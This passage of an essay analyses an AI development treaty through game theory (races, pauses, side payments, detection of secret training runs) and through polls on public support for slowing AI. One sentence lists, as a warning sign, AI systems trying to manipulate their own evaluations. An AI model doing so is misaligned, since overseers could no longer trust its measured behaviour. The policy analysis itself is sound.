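The economist Scott Barrett developed this theory for environmental treaties. His paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from the fact that no third party can make states such as the United States or China keep an agreement, the way a court can make a company honor a contract. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing: each party must do better by keeping to it than by breaking it, given how the others would respond.

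Suppose two countries, A and B, can each limit AI development. A country that does so loses 6, and each country gains 4 from the added safety. These numbers are invented. The table gives A's result and then B's.

| | B limits AI | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A limits AI | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| A does not | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 by not limiting AI, and the same is true for B. So neither limits AI, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 2. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. If a treaty imposes a penalty of 4 on any country that fails to limit AI, cheating on a partner that complies brings 0 instead of 4, so both countries prefer to comply.

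If A bears a burden of 7 and B a burden of 5, A has a net gain of 1 and B a net gain of 3. A may resent this, but it still does better by complying than by cheating or having no treaty. Unequal shares do make enforcement harder, however. The penalty must now exceed 3 to deter A from cheating, whereas anything above 2 would be enough if the shares were equal. If A's burden were 9, it would be worse off than with no treaty, and it would sign only if the others punished it for staying out.

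Punishing a country usually also hurts the countries that punish it. A state that stops selling chips to a country that violates the treaty, for example, loses those sales. Barrett concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the largest gains, because countries are then most tempted to free ride and few governments would carry out the severe penalties needed to deter them.

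Barrett also argues that a penalty large enough to deter states from staying out of a treaty or leaving it is enough to deter cheating too, because the worst a party can credibly do is behave as if it had never joined. The Montreal Protocol threatened non-members with trade restrictions, and when Russia seemed about to break the rules, the other parties made clear that it could face the same restrictions. At Kyoto, by contrast, negotiators concentrated on targets and timetables and gave little thought to participation or enforcement. Barrett thinks they should first have asked what kind of agreement they could enforce.

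The Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible because the restrictions also protected members, who feared that factories would move to countries outside the treaty. The same reasoning applies fairly well to AI. Members that refused to sell chips to non-members would lose revenue, but they would also keep forbidden training runs from moving to those countries.

Barrett doesn't dismiss fairness entirely. He considers sanctions acceptable only against free riders, not against countries that have no interest in solving the problem. He also says that payments to developing countries helped make the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions fair. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warns that strong trade restrictions may lack legitimacy as well as credibility.

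The number of countries also matters. Two countries that expect to deal with each other for decades can deter cheating by threatening to cheat in return. But after a violation, states may all prefer to renegotiate and start afresh rather than carry out a punishment that harms them all, which weakens the threat. Barrett finds that full cooperation can survive this problem between two countries but may not among three or more. A treaty that depends mainly on the United States and China may therefore be easier to sustain than one that also needs Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

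### A model of the race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a game of this kind to ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interests. Their preprint is the source of the "Subversion" outcome that The New Indian Express cited against Amodei. Fairness plays no part in the model. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and four quantities determine which choice is better:

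- The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. At 0 the two states are level.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) falls on both states. If C is 3, losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) is higher when states are less sure whether anyone can build superintelligence, and a lead then counts for less.

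Roussel and colleagues estimate that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses runs no such risk. They base the 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. These surveys support a figure near 15% but not that exact number, so it is best treated as an assumption.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. From these formulas Roussel and colleagues derive how large C must be before each state prefers to pause. If the leader pauses, the follower will too when

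C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

If the follower races, the leader will still pause when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

Swapping P and 1 − P gives the same conditions for the other state.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, values that Roussel and colleagues use for one of their charts, racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds by about 4.5. If both states make the same choice, the leader has a 55% chance of winning near parity (Δ = 0.02) and an 88% chance with a large gap (Δ = 0.2). For the follower in the large-gap case, the first condition becomes 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.881 − 1, or about 3.6.

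| Lowest C at which a state pauses | Near parity | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | 1.3 | Any |
| Leader, if the follower races | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Follower, if the leader pauses | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Follower, if the leader races | 9.8 | 16.4 |

An outcome is stable if neither state could gain by changing its own choice. When C is 1, the only stable outcome in either case is for both states to race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Each government may know that racing is dangerous, but it fears its rival's victory more.

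When C is 3 and the states are near parity, each will pause or race depending on which it expects the other to do, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In this situation, called Trust, diplomacy and inspections could decide the result, because each government wants the moratorium and needs only to believe that the other will keep to it.

In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is for both states to pause. This requires a C of about 7.9 when the states are near parity, but only 3.6 when the gap between them is large, because a leader that is far ahead has little to gain from taking risks.

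Subversion occurs with a large gap when C is between 1.4 and 3.6. The leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower races.

Greater uncertainty about the technology makes pausing more attractive. If σ doubles to 0.2, a follower almost level with the leader will join a pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.8. A breakthrough that convinced both governments that superintelligence was within reach would reduce this uncertainty, so it could make a treaty harder to agree on unless it also frightened them.

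### Paying the follower to pause

With a large gap and a C of 3, the formulas give the following results, multiplied by 100 and rounded, with the leader's first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 88, 12 | 45, 15 |
| Leader races | 39, −41 | 30, −35 |

If both states pause, the follower has a 12% chance of winning a prize worth 100, for an expected value of 12. If it races alone, its chance rises to 38%, but the risk of losing control reduces the average value of winning to 40, so its expected value is about 15. The follower therefore races to gain about 3, and the leader loses 43 as a result.

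Roussel and colleagues do not consider side payments, so this example uses their formulas but is not one of their results. Suppose the leader offers the follower 5 on condition that it pauses. The follower then pauses, because it gets 17 for pausing and 15 for racing. The leader keeps 83, compared with 45 if the follower raced. Any payment between about 3 and 43 would leave both states better off than if the follower raced. Even a leader that cares nothing for fairness therefore has a reason to change how the treaty's benefits are divided.

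The payment could take a form other than cash. In the same example, the follower would also pause if losing the race safely were worth an eighth as much as winning it, instead of nothing. A share of the leader's future AI revenue might achieve this, if the follower believed the leader would pay it.

The leader would have to pay more if secret racing were harder to detect, because a follower that thought it could race in secret might take the money and race anyway. If a follower that was caught would lose only the payment, the payment multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 3.2, the follower's unrounded gain from racing. With a 50% chance of detection, the leader would need to pay a little over 6, and with a 10% chance, about 32. Below roughly 7%, the required payment would exceed the leader's gain from the pause, so no payment would work.

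The North Pacific fur seal treaty is an early example of such a bargain. In the *International Convention—Fur Seals* (1911), the United States, Great Britain, Japan and Russia banned hunting seals at sea. Countries that owned breeding islands gave a share of the skins to those that stopped hunting at sea. In *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, Barrett lists this redistribution among the reasons the treaty succeeded, along with measures to enforce participation and compliance and to keep newcomers out. A sealing ship at sea was much easier to spot than a secret training run would be, so an AI treaty could not rely on payments alone.

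Barrett is also sceptical about what payments can achieve without enforcement. He argues that the hard part of the ozone agreement became getting rich countries to pay, since poor countries would not take part otherwise. A country leading in AI might likewise stop paying a follower once the follower had closed its programme.

The model partly supports both Amodei and his critics on export controls. If chip restrictions widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.4, the follower would be slightly more inclined to race, since it would pause only if C were at least 4.1, compared with 3.6 before. But its chance of winning if it raced alone would fall from 38% to 8%.

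### What the model leaves out

Even with a "pause", someone in this model eventually builds superintelligence, though more safely, and the leader still wins 88% of the time when the gap is large. The model therefore fits a slower, more careful race better than the decades-long halt that MIRI wants. During a halt that long, a follower might have time to catch up by other means, or decide that permanent second place was intolerable.

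The results also depend heavily on assumed values. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, the follower in the large-gap case would pause only if C were at least 5.9. Nobody can measure C, and the model uses the same value for both states, though Trump presumably puts it much lower than MIRI's researchers do. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see C as higher, citing Biden's executive order, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and the new safety institutes. This evidence is weak, since Trump had already revoked the order and a state can sign a declaration or set up an institute without giving up its place in the race.

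Each state has only two options, and a speed limit of the kind Amodei proposes isn't one of them. The states also choose only once, so they can't punish a violation later. Roussel and colleagues expect that a moratorium would be harder to sustain with more states.

The example also leaves out domestic politics. The leader gains 38 overall by paying 5, but taxpayers would provide the money, and voters may never notice the benefit, which is a danger avoided. A president who faces an election in two years may therefore reject a deal that would serve the country over twenty years.

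Other modellers assume that states want different things. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus the product of its rival's capability and a number representing the strength of the rivalry. If that number is 1, the two states' security scores always add up to zero, so one state can gain only what the other loses, and no treaty could benefit both, however it divided the burdens. Real governments surely also want their citizens to survive, but the more they care about their relative position, the less room there is for any deal.

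### A pact without trust

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two governments don't need trust or shared values to make a treaty, because neither benefits if AI escapes human control. She is responding to the common view that their distrust of each other is a decisive objection to any treaty. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, suggests that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or trying to manipulate their own evaluations. Both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development when those signs appeared. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but argues that cheating only has to be detectable and have serious enough consequences that complying is the rational choice.

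Another two-country game gives an estimate of how detectable cheating must be to deter it. In the baseline example of *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors discover the secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own and both get 1.0. If q is the chance of timely discovery, cheating brings 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is less than 2.5 once q exceeds about 32%. Inspectors could therefore deter a rational government even if they missed two out of three violations.

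That is a much lower standard than most people would expect, and it may be too low. At that level of inspection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A defence minister unsure whether the rival was rational, or how much it valued winning, would want better odds.

Inspections would also have to improve over time. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so the later a secret programme began, the faster it could catch up and the less time inspectors would have to find it. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it started at once, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the treaty was worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about 32 months, and doubling it would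 rule out the treaty from the start.

The division of the stakes also affects how long the treaty can last, even though neither country in the game cares about fairness. The treaty can last 19 months if each side would win half of the strategic control in an open race. If the leader would win 55%, it can last only about 11 months, and at 60% only about 3, because the follower has less to gain from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. If the leader would win only 45%, the follower has more to gain and the treaty can last about 26 months. Gan chose these values for illustration, and they do not predict how long a real treaty would last. But the game shows that a treaty can fail because one party gains too little from it, even if neither party feels unfairly treated.

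Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as an open question whether states would accept the monitoring that a verifiable agreement needs. If states refused, a low detection threshold would help little.

### Fairness as a bargaining tool

In the side-payment example, self-interest limits the payment to between 3 and 43 but doesn't settle the amount. The leader would like to pay 4 and the follower would like to receive 42, and each would probably call its own figure fair.

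Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, found evidence that parties to the climate talks appeal to fairness out of self-interest. In 2004 they sent a questionnaire to about 1,500 people involved in climate policy, and 230 responded. They asked how strongly the EU, the United States, Russia, and a group of developing countries including China would support four standards: equal emissions per person, equal percentage cuts, polluter pays, and ability to pay. They also estimated what each standard would cost each party in 2020.

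The more a standard would cost the EU, Russia or the United States, the less respondents expected that party to support it. For example, 78% expected the EU to strongly support the polluter-pays rule, its cheapest option if based on current emissions, but only 40% expected it to strongly support equal emissions per person, its most expensive option. One exception was that only 30% expected strong American support for ability to pay, which by 2020 would have been the cheapest standard for the United States. For the developing countries, Lange and colleagues found no significant link between cost and expected support.

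The survey measured what insiders thought each party wanted, and some respondents may have assumed that governments follow their interests. Respondents were also less likely to see self-interest in their own side's position than the other side was. Among respondents from the developing countries, 75% said that material self-interest played an important role in their own group's position, while 97% of respondents from the EU said this of the developing countries. For the EU's position, the figures were 71% among respondents from the developing countries and 52% among those from the EU. The survey can't show whether negotiators choose a convenient standard cynically or come to believe in it.

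An AI treaty would invite the same behaviour. American negotiators would probably find an equal percentage cut fair, since it preserves their lead, while Chinese negotiators would find equal shares per person fairer. *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, an earlier version of the study, predicted that parties would push hardest for standards that hurt those with the most bargaining power. Smaller states might therefore prefer whichever rule hurt the United States most.

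A self-serving argument can still be correct. A polluter-pays rule, for example, isn't wrong just because it suits the EU. Governments also wouldn't make such arguments if nobody responded to them. Lange and colleagues assume that a party without a fairness argument loses bargaining power. If they are right, a good argument could raise the follower's payment from 5 to 20, and the treaty would still leave both countries better off than a race would.

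Sincere beliefs about fairness may make a treaty harder to agree on than cynical appeals to fairness do. A country behind in AI development that only wanted as much as possible would accept a small offer if it were sure that the leading country would offer no more. If it believed it deserved much more, it might turn down the same offer and race, even though racing would leave it worse off.

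## Whether citizens would accept the costs

A president who paid a rival to pause, or gave up a lead in AI, would have to explain the deal to the voters who bore its burdens. Pollsters have asked tens of thousands of people about AI since late 2025. Most respondents want safety to come first, but the questions rarely describe anything like a treaty, and the answers depend heavily on what people think they would give up.

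### An experiment in seven countries

The most informative study is a conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. Respondents chose between proposals with randomly varied features, so that the researchers could measure the effect of each feature.

Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally.

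People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each. These averages include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. By a rough calculation from the published figures, people chose safety about 60% of the time when the other proposal was for innovation, and international rules about 53% of the time when the other was for national rules.

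The countries differed more on the level of the rules than on their aim. The second column below gives average agreement that AI "requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Agreement | Preference for safety over innovation | Preferred level of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Weak | National |
| UK | 5.54 | Strong | International |
| US | 5.40 | Strong | No clear preference |
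| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Moderate | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Moderate | International |
| India | 4.77 | Weak | International |

### Why China and the United States differ

A treaty depends above all on the United States and China, the two countries where respondents did not prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg think people's views may follow their country's competitive position, as other researchers have found for trade and environmental policy. International rules would give Brazil some say over American and Chinese companies, but would require the United States to share the say it already has over its own.

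Alternatively, people may want whichever rules could protect them. A German who fears a Californian company's model can't get much protection from Berlin alone, while an American can ask Congress to act. But national rules protect nobody from a foreign army's AI, so if protection were the main motive, Americans and Chinese should have preferred international rules for warfare. Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules. Competitive position therefore seems to explain more, although Chinese respondents, who favoured government authority more strongly than anyone else, may also have been influenced by trust in their own government. With only two leading powers in the sample, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

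The American result suggests that an American government would gain little by praising international cooperation and more by explaining how the treaty makes people safer. It does not show opposition to a treaty. Across the seven countries, people who would give up some national sovereignty to solve global problems had a sizeable preference for international rules, while people who would not had essentially none. A treaty's supporters would need to win over the second group, since foreign inspections limit sovereignty.

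Treaty negotiators may also care less about safety than the public does. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety was 8.5 points smaller among respondents with a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among respondents with none of these. An official who judged public opinion by talking to colleagues would probably underestimate how much caution voters want.

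### How much slower, and at what price

Pollsters in 2026 asked more directly about slowing AI down, and some mentioned what people would have to give up. On 24–28 September, the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said it was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The question didn't mention giving anything up, so these answers don't show whether respondents would accept a sacrifice to slow AI down.

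Quinnipiac University's poll of Americans, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards. According to El Balad, respondents supported this even if it slowed development. Respondents also chose among several speeds for AI development. Of those who answered, 30% wanted to pause work on powerful systems until someone could assess their safety, 47% wanted to slow down for the same reason, 14% wanted to keep the present pace, and 5% wanted to speed up. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

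In a poll for Politico on 13–15 September, the British research firm Public First asked whether AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or whether developers should continue in order to gain "significant benefits". The firm questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, according to IRTAFAX (2026). Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK, Digi24 reports, and between 30% and 40% in each country wanted to continue. In the United States, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

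In one poll, 48% of Americans supported a pause when the alternative was to continue. In another, which also let people choose to slow down, only 30% did. The polls differ in other ways, so the extra option may not explain the whole gap. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. On this evidence, the American public is closer to Amodei's speed limit than to the halt that MIRI proposes.

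### Falling behind

A treaty could also cause a country to fall behind its rivals, and several American polls covered this concern. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters. The AP-NORC result on China comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), and the Quinnipiac results come from El Balad.

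| Pollster | What respondents considered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Importance of competing with China | Slightly under half: extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac | Importance of competing with China | 69%: important |
| Pew | Importance of leading the world in AI | 43%: extremely or very important; 34%: somewhat |
| Quinnipiac | Safety against staying ahead | 81%: safety first |
| Change Research | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority: stricter rules |
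| Fox News | Careful development against rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10: careful development |

Many Americans say that competition matters when pollsters ask only about that, but most choose safety when asked to choose between the two. The same people often give both answers. If 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before staying ahead and 69% thought competing with China was important, at least 50% must have said both. These answers are consistent, since a person can want the country to compete and still consider safety more important.

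The wording accounts for some of the differences in the table. In Pew's poll, 43% of Americans gave one of the two strongest answers about the importance of leading, but the figure rises to 77% if "somewhat important" is included. A politician could therefore quote the same poll to show that either a minority or a large majority of Americans care about the lead.

Many Americans also don't believe that the United States leads in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced and only 12% thought the United States was, while 18% called them equal and 33% weren't sure. A voter who thinks China is already ahead gives up little by accepting rules that might let it take the lead. This weakens the Change Research result as evidence that Americans would sacrifice their position for safety. But in an earlier Change Research survey in March 2025, a majority wanted both to keep the American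 lead and to slow China down.

These questions also concern what the respondent's own country should do, without saying whether its rivals would do the same. A treaty that bound both the United States and China might make people safer without their country falling behind, so the polls may understate support for one. They may also overstate it, because respondents did not have to consider measures such as letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

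Republicans would probably be harder to persuade. In the Politico poll, 44% of Trump's 2024 voters favored a pause and 40% favored continuing. Nearly half said the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In Canada and the UK, by contrast, 53% would accept falling behind for the sake of safety, according to Digi24, though this is easier to accept in a country that is not in the lead.

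### Opinion outside the West

The six countries in the Politico poll are all rich and Western, and people elsewhere are often more hopeful about AI. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI. A cap might feel like a bigger loss in Indonesia than in Canada. But optimism doesn't rule out caution, since respondents in Brazil and South Africa also preferred safety to innovation in the conjoint experiment.

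People abroad are also divided over whether to trust the United States to regulate AI. Across 25 countries, Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 37% trusted it to do so effectively and 48% did not. Trust reached 60% or more in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya. A treaty council run by the United States and China, as in MIRI's draft, might therefore be more acceptable to people in countries such as Kenya than in a typical surveyed country, though the question did not include China as a partner.

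Evidence about Chinese opinion is very thin. Lundgren and Tallberg questioned 2,036 people in China, who agreed more strongly than respondents anywhere else that AI needs regulation. In the main analysis, they leaned towards safety, but by so little that the result could be due to chance. They liked rules made by their own government, whether those rules promoted safety or innovation. However, support for international safety rules made by governments was fairly similar in China, Europe and the United States, which is the most encouraging finding for a treaty.

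All of this comes from one online panel, in which 46% of the Chinese respondents were highly educated. People in an authoritarian state may also hesitate to criticise their government in a survey. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't ask anyone about a pause, a compute cap or staying in second place behind the United States, and they didn't separately measure the views of the party officials, officers and company heads whose support Xi would need. Public First left China out of its six-country poll, and also out of an earlier one of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, according to GZERO Media (2026).

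### Whether support would last

Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary how the costs of international rules would be divided among states. Their experiment therefore can't show whether an American would accept a 40% cut in computing power more readily if China made the same cut, or whether a Brazilian would support a cap in return for access to American models. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on climate and arms treaties, and the same method would work for AI. Pew asked a somewhat closer question, whether AI would affect the gap between rich and poor countries. It found that 51% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap and 7% expected AI to narrow it, but those who expect a wider gap may not be willing to pay to reduce it.

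People who chose a pause in the Politico poll did not lose a job, a pension or a medical treatment by doing so, so their answers are weak evidence that they would accept such losses. Americans who chose a pause outnumbered those who chose to continue by 17 percentage points, a lead that would disappear if slightly fewer than one in five supporters of a pause switched to continuing. Opponents of a treaty would run advertisements about factory closures and delayed cancer drugs, and some of those claims would be true. AI is also a lower priority for most people than the polls about it suggest. In Public First's 15-country survey, just over a third of respondents placed it among their top concerns for the next five years.

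A better poll would present the strongest objection to each option before respondents chose. The American think tank AIPI used this format for many of the questions in a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, described in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). In a similar poll about a treaty, pollsters could specify a sacrifice, such as a 1% lower income or a two-year wait for better medical AI, and increase it until support fell below half.

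Some people may also support a slowdown because they expect benefits that a treaty would not deliver. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by the Los Angeles Times, worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Roughly eight in ten Americans call protecting workers a high priority, about the same share as for keeping AI under human control. But a cap on frontier training runs would not keep self-driving trucks off the road, and MIRI's draft allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles. Theusch could support the treaty in a poll, then lose his job anyway and turn against it.

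Ignorance and inattention don't explain why Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents preferred safety to innovation. Only 23% answered three basic questions correctly, one of which was to pick out Anthropic as an AI company, but this group preferred safety about as much as everyone else did. People who knew more about AI were also more likely to support regulating it. About 39% of the sample failed a strict attention test, and excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger. Still, people who can't identify an AI company are unlikely to have settled views on compute caps.

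Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American policy group, expects support for a pause to fade as people experience AI's benefits. He told Politico that people had heard frightening stories about AI but had not yet felt those benefits. In every country in the Politico poll except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. Support may fade as he expects, but the differences between age groups suggest otherwise. American voters under 30 are three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month, according to Fox News, yet they are more likely to want a slower pace. This is a reason to doubt that using AI will reassure people, though it doesn't prove that using AI makes them cautious, since young people may have other concerns, such as finding a first job.

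Some of the support for a pause may be temporary, because Public First polled people in the three days after Amodei published his call for slower development, when the news was full of warnings from Anthropic employees. But the Fox News and Change Research polls had found a preference for caution months earlier. Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinion to keep changing as people experience AI's effects, and compare it to opinion on nuclear power, which has reacted strongly to prominent events. Another attack like the one on Hugging Face could raise support for a treaty, and several quiet years under a cap could lower it.

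### What a government could tell its citizens

An American government defending a treaty would do best to begin with human control of AI, which large majorities of both parties want. It would have to explain how the treaty reduced the danger and admit what remained uncertain. It could naturally appeal to its duty to protect its own citizens, but voters would want to know why a treaty protects them better than a lead in AI does.

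People who support safety but still want to compete would need to hear exactly what China had agreed to, how inspectors would check, and what would happen if China cheated. A general promise of restraint from both sides would not satisfy them.

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, but 36% of Americans think China leads. The government would first have to correct that belief, because a treaty that kept both countries in their present positions would sound to these Americans like accepting second place. But if an American president advertised the ratio, Chinese officials would find the treaty harder to defend, because they would have to explain why they had agreed to preserve the gap.

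The Chinese government could present the treaty as national rules that Chinese authorities would enforce, with foreign inspectors only checking the results. That would match what the Chinese respondents in the experiment preferred. But the description would have to be accurate, and MIRI's draft gives an American inspector more power over Chinese training runs than that.

In either country, an honest justification would name the costs before opponents did. People would want to know that they could keep using the models they have, which new products might arrive late, and how much they would pay in tax. The government would have to avoid promising to save jobs that a compute cap can't save. It would also have to say when the limits would end, or who would decide, because people who agreed to a pause for safety checks on AI did not necessarily agree to one that lasts decades.

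It would be difficult to find someone the public trusts to deliver this message. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in AI company executives. In the AP-NORC poll, only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well. Voters would be more likely to believe the case for a treaty if independent scientists published the evidence and inspectors published their findings, including violations by the voters' own country. The government would still have to justify its country's share of the burden, and pollsters have mostly asked people about safety, not about how the burden should be divided.

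## Whether fair shares raise public support

The closest evidence on how voters react to a treaty's division of costs comes from climate agreements. *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2012) used YouGov surveys of 2,000 adults each in France, Germany and the UK, and 2,500 in the United States. Bechtel and Scheve later published the study as *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013).

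The climate study was a conjoint experiment, like the seven-country one on AI. Each person saw four pairs of climate agreements and picked one from each pair. The agreements varied at random in the monthly cost to an average household, the rule for dividing costs among countries, the number of countries taking part, their share of world emissions, who checked compliance, and the penalty for missing a target.

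### Cost and the sharing rule

Cost had the largest effect. When it rose from 0.5% to 1% of GDP, which is about $107 a month for an American household, people became 10 percentage points less likely to choose an agreement. Further increases in cost reduced support at roughly the same rate.

The rule for dividing costs mattered less. Agreements were about equally popular whether they charged countries in proportion to their current emissions, charged them in proportion to their past emissions, or charged rich countries more than poor ones. Each of these rules gained roughly 5 to 7 points over a fourth, under which only rich countries paid.

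People therefore seem to have objected to exempting poor countries completely, and to have had no strong view on which formula should replace the exemption. But rich countries produced nearly all past emissions, so poor countries would pay little more if countries were charged for past emissions than if poor countries were exempt. Respondents still preferred the charge to the exemption. They may have cared more about why a country's share was small than about how small it was, or they may not have known how little poor countries had emitted.

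| Change in the agreement | Effect on support, in points |
|---|---|
| Household cost of 1% of GDP instead of 0.5% | −10 |
| Costs follow current emissions, instead of only rich countries paying | +5 to +7 |
| 80 countries take part instead of 20 | +9 |
| 160 countries take part instead of 20 | +15 |
| High penalty for missing targets instead of none | −5 |

In the United States, each extra $10 a month in costs reduced support by 1.7 percentage points. By a rough calculation, a better sharing rule could offset the support lost to $30 to $40 a month in costs, and participation by 160 countries could offset the loss from nearly $90 a month. A fair formula could therefore make up for the support lost to the costs of a moderately expensive treaty, but not a very expensive one.

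*Limiting support for environmental policies* concludes that unfairness is a bigger barrier to support for a carbon tax than cost is. In one of its experiments, 1,398 Americans each rated either a standard carbon tax or a version that was costly, ineffective or unfair. This comparison depends on how unfair and how costly the researchers made each version. The tax was also domestic, and people may resent it more when a neighbour pays too little than when a foreign country does.

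In a forced choice, a respondent who dislikes both agreements still has to pick one. The effects in the table therefore show what makes a treaty more popular, not whether a majority would vote for it. On that question, Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2023) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries for *International Attitudes Toward Global Policies* and found majority support for a global carbon price that would fund a global basic income. *Majority of citizens support development of global climate policy, study finds* (Global Government Forum, 2025) also reports broad support for dividing a global carbon budget among countries in tradable shares, apparently from the same surveys.

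Americans and Europeans dislike making only rich countries pay, so this result is more generous than might be expected. This may be because everyone would pay the same carbon price, so poor countries would contribute too, even if most of their citizens got back more than they paid.

### Paying poorer countries

If a treaty compensated states without frontier AI, taxpayers in other states would have to fund the compensation. *Obtaining public support for North-South climate funding* (Gampfer, Bernauer and Kachi, 2014) describes a conjoint experiment on a similar transfer, with about 1,500 people each in the United States and Germany. Respondents compared five pairs of schemes for helping poorer countries deal with climate change.

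Support did not depend significantly on how poor the recipients were, how much damage they expected from climate change, or how much they emitted. The efficiency of the recipient's government made a difference of about 5 to 9%, according to the researchers' summary in Good Authority, *What type of climate-change funding for developing countries do Americans and Germans* (2014).

Other donors' contributions had by far the largest effect. Support rose steeply when other countries' share of the total went from 10% to 30% or 50%, but raising it further to 70% or 90% added little. Americans and Germans would apparently accept paying a large share of the total, as long as it wasn't nearly all of it.

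These results suggest that the moral case for compensation, which rests on what latecomers lose and who created the danger, would win little public support, because neither need nor low emissions affected respondents' support. Gampfer and colleagues conclude that funds which only compensate poor countries, without helping to limit climate change, will struggle to win support. The same would probably be true of AI. An American government could more easily defend a payment to Kenya that bought inspections or kept large training runs out of the country than one it described as making up for lost opportunities. Getting Japan, the EU and China to pay their shares first would also help.

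Donors were more flexible about control. They accepted schemes in which they and recipients decided together how to spend the money, but not schemes in which recipients decided alone. Their acceptance of joint control offers some support for giving poorer states votes in the body that distributes an AI treaty's benefits.

### When other countries hold back

Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, found that most people do not want to stop cutting emissions when other countries refuse to cut theirs, which suggests that they do not care a great deal about reciprocity. They first reanalysed two sets of polls covering 26 countries. In 2009, pollsters asked people in the United States and 12 European countries whether they should do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less, or only as much as others did. On average, 79% chose doing as much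 as possible.

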